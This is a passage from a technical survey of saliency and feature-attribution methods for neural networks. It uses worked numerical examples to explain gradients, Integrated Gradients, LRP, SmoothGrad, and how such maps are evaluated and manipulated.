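Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The first then contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. But the derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. Both rankings are correct, but using one in place of the other would be misleading.

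The defence has a limit, because Baehrens and colleagues promised more than this. In their abstract, they complain that most methods do not reveal why a model predicted a particular label for a particular instance, but the gradient alone doesn't reveal that either. The defence also works better for molecules than for photographs, because few people who look at a saliency map plan to change the pixels. Researchers who construct adversarial examples do change pixels this way, as Ancona and colleagues note, making minimal alterations to an image so that a classifier fails.

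### Saturation

The gap between sensitivity and contribution is widest where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises with x, reaches 1 at x = 1, and stays there. At x = 2 the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU's derivative is 0 and so is the gradient. The only input has raised the output from 0 to 1, yet its sensitivity is zero. The zero gradient accurately describes small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 has no effect.

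Earlier sections described zero gradients at the centre of a cluster and where class probabilities are close to 1. Here a hidden unit makes the output flat over a whole range, so using the class score instead of the probability doesn't help.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature get a nonzero score if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They call this axiom Sensitivity(a), which is confusing because sensitivity analysis does not satisfy it.

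Removing one feature at a time can fail in a similar way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* has an example with two inputs, which amounts to

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At (1, 1) the output is 1 and both derivatives are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep the ReLU off. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. An image with two equally good clues, such as two visible wheels, could produce the same pattern.

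### Gradient × input

The simplest repair multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the input:

R_i = xi·(∂f/∂xi)

This is the input version of the gradient × activation score for hidden units. In a linear model without a bias it gives exactly the terms wi·xi. Montavon and colleagues point out that it also divides up the whole output of a ReLU network, provided that the network has no biases. Multiplying every input of such a network by a positive number t multiplies every weighted sum by t, and no ReLU switches on or off. So f(t·x) = t·f(x), and differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives

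Σ_i xi·(∂f/∂xi) = f(x)

Most networks have biases, and a single bias is enough to make the result fail. The small network at (2, 1) has a gradient of (2, −4), so its scores are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × (−4) = −4. They add up to 0, but S is 1. The missing 1 comes from the bias of −1 at h2, which reaches the output through a weight of −1. Without that bias, the gradient and both scores would be the same, but S would be 0, equal to the sum of the scores.

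A bias can also make the scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* considers a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.999, the output and the scores for x and the bias are all zero. At x = 10.001, the output is only 0.001, but gradient × input assigns 10.001 to x and −10 to the bias.

The method takes no more computation than a plain gradient, but it still has the saturation problem. In the one-input example, multiplying the input of 2 by the gradient of 0 still gives 0. Like gradient × activation, the method has a baseline of zero, so a black pixel stored as zero always scores zero, even if the network recognises an object by its blackness. Multiplying by the input makes maps look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the original photograph.

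### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over the route from a baseline to the input, instead of taking it only at the end. With x′ for the baseline, the score of input i is

IG_i = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the saturation example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where the point is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

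The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, because the integral of a function's slope is its total change. This holds for any function that meets some technical conditions. For the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), where S is 0, the line passes through the points (2α, α). Unit h2 stays off until α reaches 1/3, so the gradient is (3, −3) on the first third of the line and (2, −4) on the rest. The averages are 7/3 and −11/3. Multiplying them by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives scores of 4.67 for x1 and −3.67 for x2, which add up to 1. By this measure x1 matters more, although x2 has the larger sensitivity.

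However, the scores depend on the baseline. From a baseline of (1, 1), where S is −1, only x1 has to change to reach (2, 1), so x1 gets a score of 2 and x2 gets 0. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first accounts for a rise in S from 0 to 1 and the second for a rise from −1 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and whose output is close to zero. For images they use black, although they say random noise would also qualify. A low output is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph to bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and traces of the alteration could then show up in the contribution scores. For text they set the word vectors to zero, which does not correspond to any valid text. "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" reports sensible results for DNA with either the average frequencies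 of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence. Many other kinds of data have no obvious neutral input.

Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For f = min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, the smaller input. Shapley values, an older method from game theory, average over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, and attribute 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective". They had argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report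 these counterexamples and give four other sets of axioms that each single out the method, though such proofs are persuasive only to readers who accept the axioms.

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. The extra computation has been worthwhile in some cases. In a network that predicts molecular activity, they noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to a design flaw that made the network treat those atoms alike.

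DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, approximates the same idea with a single backward pass. It replaces each ReLU's derivative with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and the score of x is again 0.5 × 2 = 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores usually correlate highly with those of Integrated Gradients, but not in networks that multiply activations.

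### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output's value instead of its derivative. Bach and colleagues proposed it in 2015. The output unit receives a relevance equal to f(x), and each unit k then passes its relevance R_k down to the units j that feed into it. The shares R_{j←k} have to satisfy a conservation rule:

Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k

The relevance of unit j is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. If every unit obeys the rule, the relevances in each layer, including the pixel layer, add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which no junction in a circuit can create or destroy.

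Conservation does not determine the shares, so LRP also needs a propagation rule. The basic one divides relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to the weighted sum:

R_{j←k} = (a_j·w_jk / Σ_i a_i·w_ik)·R_k

Here a_j is the activation of unit j and w_jk is the weight from j to k. In the small network at (2, 1), the output has a relevance of 1. Units h1, h2 and h3 contribute 3, −2 and 0 to the output. These contributions add up to 1, so they are also the units' relevances.

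In the next step, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1 to the sum at h1, so x1 receives 6 and x2 receives −3 of h1's relevance of 3. At h2 the contributions are 2 and 1, so x1 receives −1.33 and x2 receives −0.67 of h2's relevance of −2. The totals are 4.67 for x1 and −3.67 for x2, the same as for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The two methods agree only in networks as simple as this one.

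That calculation gave the bias at h2 no relevance. In the version of LRP that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the bias also gets a share, so the inputs get 4 and −4 and the bias gets 1. The input scores match those from gradient × input. *Not Just a Black Box* had shown that this version of LRP reduces to gradient × input when all the nonlinear functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

Another difficulty arises when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 5 and −4.99 to a sum of 0.01, a relevance of 1 splits into 500 and −499. The usual remedy is to add a small number ε to the absolute value of the denominator, which here is the sum. With ε = 0.01, the shares become 250 and −249.5, which total only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Samek, Binder and colleagues acknowledge that ε relaxes the conservation rule.

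The αβ-rule avoids cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. It passes down α times the relevance through the positive contributions and −β times the relevance through the negative ones, with α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions. In the small network, h1 then gets all the relevance and passes all of it to x1.

| Method, at (2, 1) where S = 1 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
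|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sensitivity | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 4.67 | −3.67 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule, no share for biases | 4.67 | −3.67 | 1 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both LRP rows conserve relevance, but only one gives any to x2. Montavon and colleagues offer some theoretical justification for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, showing that it amounts to a Taylor expansion at each layer if no bias is positive. But much of their advice on choosing a rule is practical. They recommend α = 1 with β = 0 as a default for hidden layers, a different rule for pixels, and α = 2 with β = 1 if the maps are too diffuse. If none of these gives satisfactory maps, they suggest trying more rules and keeping whichever does best when the highest-scoring pixels are removed. Someone who follows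 that advice can't then use the same test as independent evidence for the method. Samek, Montavon and colleagues agree that no single rule suits all models and data sets.

LRP also depends on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input, but the basic rule without a share for biases can give them different attributions. At (3, 1), where the output is 1, it gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because gradients with respect to the inputs depend only on the function. Giving different attributions for the same function is a serious fault if the aim is to explain that function, but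 less so if the aim is to understand what happens inside one particular network.

LRP also fails to fix the saturation example. At x = 2, the ReLU term in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0, so the whole output of f comes from the constant 1, which is a bias, and x gets no relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless group LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that steps over flat regions.

### The impossibility result

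Completeness seems to be the property that sensitivity lacks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that completeness has a drawback in methods that are also linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average baseline output if there are several baselines. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

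Suppose a user wants to tell from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Any procedure for deciding this from the scores has two success rates, one for recognising models whose output rises and one for recognising models whose output falls, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that these two rates can't add up to more than 1, so no procedure can have a higher total than a coin toss, which has a rate of 0.5 for each.

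With a single feature, the reason is easy to see. Completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), so the score contains no information about what the function does near x. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

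Raising the feature slightly would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's, but all three have the same score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can always build a model in which the feature acts alone. The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is rich enough to include such counterexamples. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and these methods are reliable for them.

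Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For very small changes they are provably reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can distinguish features to which the output is locally sensitive from the rest, while complete and linear methods can't, however small the neighbourhood. Their proof chooses the size of the neighbourhood separately for each model, although their wording suggests that one size would work for all. That size can't be determined from the gradient. A function can be flat at x and rise steeply a little further on, so plain gradients have no guarantee for changes of a fixed size either.

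For a similar reason, the theorem does not apply to gradient × input or LRP, since biases generally prevent their scores from being complete in this sense. This is not a reason to prefer them, because they have no guarantee of their own.

To test whether the worst-case theorem matters for trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the output's change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it used individual pixels, while people usually read maps of these scores by region.

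The paper's own remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on many altered inputs. If the model's output never changes faster than its input, five random trials are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, that a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same formula requires roughly 20,000 trials.

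Later replies have not overturned the theorem, but some propose ways around it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising, on the grounds that a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear model. This understates the result, because the counterexamples can be as simple as the functions in the table above. The paper also proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones, and proves a positive result for such scores.

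In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) follow the advice to optimise directly for the task. Their method learns to rank the parts of a language model by importance. It trains the ranking so that, for any number k, the model keeps its behaviour when only the top k parts retain their normal activations. They argue that the theorem does not apply because only the order matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. They also prove that a single step of this training yields, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. Further steps can correct those scores, but the user has to train a new ranking for each task, which took 5,000 steps in some of their experiments. A plain gradient needs one backward pass per example.

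## Testing sensitivity maps on images

A relevance map ranks the pixels of an image, and a good one should rank the most important pixels highest. The most common way to test this is to destroy pixels in that order and measure the class score, which should fall faster for a better map.

### Replacing patches with noise

In 2015 Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a general test for photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, used a map to rank the patches, and replaced them one at a time with random colours, starting with the highest-ranked. Each patch covered 0.157% of the image, so 100 replacements changed 15.7% of it. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

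Let f(x_k) be the class score after k replacements and L the number of replacements. The measure for one image is the average drop in the score:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ_k (f(x_0) − f(x_k)), with k running from 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose a score starts at 10, and after each of three patch replacements it is 6, 4 and 4 under one map and 9, 7 and 4 under another. Both end at 4, but the average drop is (0 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4 for the first map and only 2.5 for the second, because the first ranked the important patches higher.

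Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity, the DeconvNet and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with a random order of patches. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP did best on all three data sets, followed by the DeconvNet and then sensitivity. On SUN397, sensitivity did worse than the random order.

The same network, trained on images from MIT Places, classified both collections of scenes. On MIT Places, sensitivity beat the random order, at least for the first replacements. Samek and colleagues therefore attribute the SUN397 result to the mismatch between that dataset and the training images. Training shapes the class score near the training images, but further away the score can vary locally in ways that training has not corrected, and a derivative measures that local variation. This explanation is plausible, but they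 did not test it separately.

The winning method, LRP, was their own, but they used settings from earlier work instead of tuning it for the test, and the test does not use LRP's conservation rule.

The noise patches are a more serious problem. If a network behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar scenes, it should behave even less predictably on a photograph covered in squares of coloured noise. A falling score may then reflect the network's reaction to the noise rather than the loss of the pixels underneath. The test also doesn't measure what a derivative describes. As Samek and colleagues acknowledge, a gradient identifies one particular direction of change, while random colours are large changes in arbitrary directions. The result shows that sensitivity is a poor guide to this kind of damage, but the derivatives may still be correct.

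Samek and colleagues also compared the maps' file sizes, because noisy images compress badly. As PNG files, the sensitivity maps averaged 177 to 183 kilobytes and the LRP maps 154 to 155. This confirms that sensitivity maps are noisier, although a less noisy map can still be wrong.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unnatural images affect accuracy. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification therefore remained, and most of the original drop came from testing the network on images unlike those it was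 trained on.

Their own test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", therefore includes retraining:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged images and average their accuracy on the damaged test images.

Lower accuracy means a better map. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They removed features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve useless features were gone.

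They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). Several of these combine the gradients from 15 copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Two of the rankings, one random and one from an edge detector, did not use the network.

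| Order in which 90% of pixels are removed | Accuracy on Birdsnap | Accuracy on Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient, with its sign | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad, with its sign | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Plain gradients did worse than a random order. This result is often held against them, but it may have happened because the ranking kept the sign of the derivative, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had discarded in their saliency maps. A signed ranking puts the pixels with the most negative derivatives last, so they remain after the top 90% are removed. These pixels are among the most sensitive in the image and may well lie on the object. That would also explain why SmoothGrad, which concentrates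 the map on the object, did even worse.

The results for squared values support this reading. Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient, so that pixels were ranked only by the gradient's size, and this ranking did slightly better than a random one. In this test, a plain saliency map is therefore barely better than chance, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are far better.

A problem with retraining is that it tests new networks, not the one the map was meant to explain. If a photograph contains two equally good clues and the original network used only one, removing that clue doesn't lower a new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues accept that this redundancy can make a good ranking score poorly, which is one reason they test removing several different fractions of the pixels.

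*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that new networks trained on the damaged images can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, a grey blob in the shape of a bird still indicates a bird. This would make a map that outlines objects accurately look worse than it is.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry a map is. This could affect the two winners, which tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A network can often infer a missing pixel's colour from its neighbours, but not if they are missing too. Part of the winners' lead may therefore come from removing solid regions, regardless of where those regions are.

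### Why the maps are noisy

A plain sensitivity map of a photograph usually shows scattered bright specks that only roughly resemble the object. One reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, a network can compute max(x1, x2) for positive inputs as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), whose gradient jumps where x1 = x2.

| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
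| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | (1, 0) |
| (0.99, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |

Changing x1 by 0.02 moves the output by only 0.01 but shifts all of the sensitivity from one input to the other. At x1 = x2 the derivative does not exist. With the usual convention that the slope of ReLU at zero is 0, a program returns (0, 1) there. If the network computes the same function as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), the program returns (1, 0). Neither answer makes sense for two inputs that play identical roles. Max-pooling computes this kind of function over every block of a feature map, so the sensitivities of a convolutional network with max-pooling have many such jumps.

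The jumps become more frequent in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 for networks with random weights, one input and 200 units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

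They also proved how fast the resemblance disappears. Take two inputs that each activate half of the units in every layer, with a quarter of the units active for both. For a unit that lies L layers below the output, the correlation between its derivatives at the two inputs is

1/2^L

The derivative is a sum over the routes from the unit to the output that pass only through active units. Only half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other, so each layer halves the fraction of routes that the two derivatives share. After ten layers, the correlation is 1/1,024.

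Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, preserve much more of the correlation because they add each block's input to its output, so signals can bypass the block. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed simplified residual networks and found that the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L when the network also normalises its activations. For 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's own contribution is scaled down by a factor of ten.

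These results apply to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The results give a reason to expect noisy gradients in deep networks, but not a way to predict how noisy a trained image classifier's gradients will be.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tested a trained network, Inception v3, by moving a photograph in tiny steps towards a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. This example covers only one pixel in one photograph, so it does not show how common such fluctuations are.

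### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues concluded that the gradient at a single point means less than an average over its surroundings. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient each time, and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇S_c(x + ε_i)

Each ε_i is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values worked well, and that increasing the number of samples beyond 50 made little visible difference. A map with 50 samples takes 50 backward passes instead of one.

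For max(x1, x2) with σ = 0.1 and many samples, the smoothed gradient is about (0.53, 0.47) at (1.01, 1) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.99, 1). The jump has almost disappeared, and the two inputs get nearly equal scores, as they should.

SmoothGrad also changes which function the map describes. The average of the gradients over noisy copies is the gradient of the average class score over those copies, so a SmoothGrad map is an accurate sensitivity map of a blurred version of the class score. This is an improvement if the fluctuations are meaningless. But Smilkov and colleagues admit that the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, in which case SmoothGrad hides real information about the network.

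Smoothing the gradient also does not solve the saturation problem. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the plain gradient is zero, and the smoothed gradient with σ = 0.5 is only about 0.02.

Smilkov and colleagues compared sensitivity maps by eye on 200 random images. They found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. They say that no ground truth exists for a quantitative test. Their impressions depend on how they display the maps, because a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless one caps these outliers, for instance at the 99th percentile, a map can look almost entirely black.

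The added noise can also create errors. A pure white pixel becomes brighter than white in half of the noisy copies, which is impossible in a real photograph. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid samples add noise to the map. It puts their share at 12.62% in its experiment and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce them.

### Randomising the weights

People who judge a map by whether it highlights the object can be misled, because a method can do that without using anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks. For the first, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. For the second, they trained smaller networks on data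 with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which combines the gradient and the DeconvNet, failed. Its maps stayed nearly the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

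The bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation had dropped to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the outline of the bird comes from the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues present the checks as a way to rule methods out, and passing them is weak evidence that a map is right. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so it changes whenever the weights do. A map that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would also pass.

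Even plain gradients can pick out edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter to the image, followed by a ReLU, and adds up the results. A pixel affects nine of these ReLUs, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform area, all nine are on or all nine are off, so every pixel there has the same derivative. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the derivative changes and the edge shows up in the map, even if the filter is random.

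*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) questions whether a map that changes when the weights are randomized must originally have shown what the network had learned. Random weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, so the map could change because it has become noisier.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight check also depends on the data. When a photograph has one prominent object, a map that only traces edges looks much like a map that identifies the relevant pixels. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different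 maps for a random network, so this version of the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

Experiments with two objects also address a more important question, whether gradients mark the features that a network uses. The researcher decides which object determines the label, so there is a right answer to compare the map with. The result is encouraging for plain gradients, but only at the level of whole objects in artificial scenes. It doesn't show that the brightest pixels within the object matter most.

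### Changing the map without changing the prediction

If gradients fluctuate over tiny distances, someone can use this to alter a map deliberately. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly. They searched for changes to the photographs that people wouldn't notice and that would disrupt the map without changing the label. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third drew the map towards a chosen region. In a photograph of a truck, the third attack moved the highlights from the truck to a cloud above it.

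When Ghorbani and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the map changed little, so the general area a map highlights is much more reliable than its ranking of individual pixels. The deliberate attacks disrupted the maps far more than random noise did. They also worked against Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

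Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They started from an image x and adjusted a copy x′ to minimise

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, g is the list of the network's outputs, and γ sets how strongly to penalise a change in the outputs. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly so that its map became the map of a cat. They attacked six methods, including gradients and LRP, with 100 images each on the classifier VGG-16. Every image kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

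They explain this by the shape of the network's function. The images that give the same class score as x form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, which are extreme bends.

This suggests rounding off the kinks when computing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function:

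softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, more gradually when β is smaller. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction between two points on such a surface is at most proportional to β times the distance between them along the surface. For max(x1, x2) with β = 1, the gradient at (1.01, 1) becomes (0.5025, 0.4975), much like SmoothGrad's result. They also proved that softplus and SmoothGrad are equivalent for a network with a single unit if the noise has a suitable distribution. Softplus needs only one backward pass, but SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

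Either kind of smoothing largely restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this much less effective.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps before and after the attack to the network rather than to a fault in the gradient. Each map correctly gives the derivatives at its own image, but the network responds very differently to small changes at these two nearly identical points. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why a network called a scan malignant, because two scans that look the same and get the same diagnosis should have the same explanation.

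### Networks trained to resist small changes

Another approach is to change the network through adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause misclassification, along with their correct labels, so that small changes no longer affect the network's predictions. The saliency maps of such networks are much clearer than usual and contain recognisable structures from the photograph. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), this is true of networks that resist small changes in general, not only those trained in this way.

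A linear classifier with two classes and no bias shows one reason for this. It chooses the first class if w·x is positive and the second if it is negative. The smallest change to x that reverses the decision has length

|w·x| / ‖w‖

The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. If the classifier's weights are (1, 0), a change of length 3 is enough to reverse the decision. If the weights are (3, 4), it takes a change of length 5, the most that any choice of weights can require for this input. The more closely the weights align with the input, the larger the change needed to reverse the decision. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient plays the role of the weights as long as no unit switches on or off. Requiring a network to withstand larger changes therefore favors gradients that look like the image.

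So a clearer map is not necessarily a more accurate explanation. It may reflect the requirement for resistance, which pulls the gradient towards the whole image, not only the parts that distinguish one class from another. The clear map also describes the retrained network, so it can't explain the original network's predictions.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that adversarial training makes gradient maps significantly harder to manipulate. The training did not bring the maps closer to maps of where people looked in photographs of birds. The top 5% of pixels in the two kinds of map overlapped by 33.4% without adversarial training and by 31.8% to 34.2% with it, depending on the strength of the training.

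### From convolutional networks to transformers

The tests by Samek, Hooker, Adebayo, Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues mostly used convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids of the two designs, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects.

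One measure is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object's outline. A random map would average 18%, because the objects cover 18% of the image area.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 44% | 46% | 58% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (the original transformer design) | 30% | 40% | 40% | 56% |
| Swin-B (attention within local windows) | 29% | 37% | 39% | 51% |
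| MaxViT-S (local and global attention) | 28% | 38% | 44% | 60% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (a faster form of attention) | 38% | 45% | 57% | 27% |

Plain gradients located the object less well on all four transformers in the table than on ResNet-50. The result was the same on a cruder measure. The brightest pixel of the plain gradient map fell inside a box around the object in 82% of images for ResNet-50, but in only 58% to 65% for ViT-B/16, Swin-B, MaxViT-S and PVT-v2. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 60% of the time.

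The maps were also less stable. Nishankar and colleagues altered each image slightly and measured how much the map changed relative to its size. For plain gradients, the relative change was 0.77 on ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad reduced these to 0.24 and 0.70.

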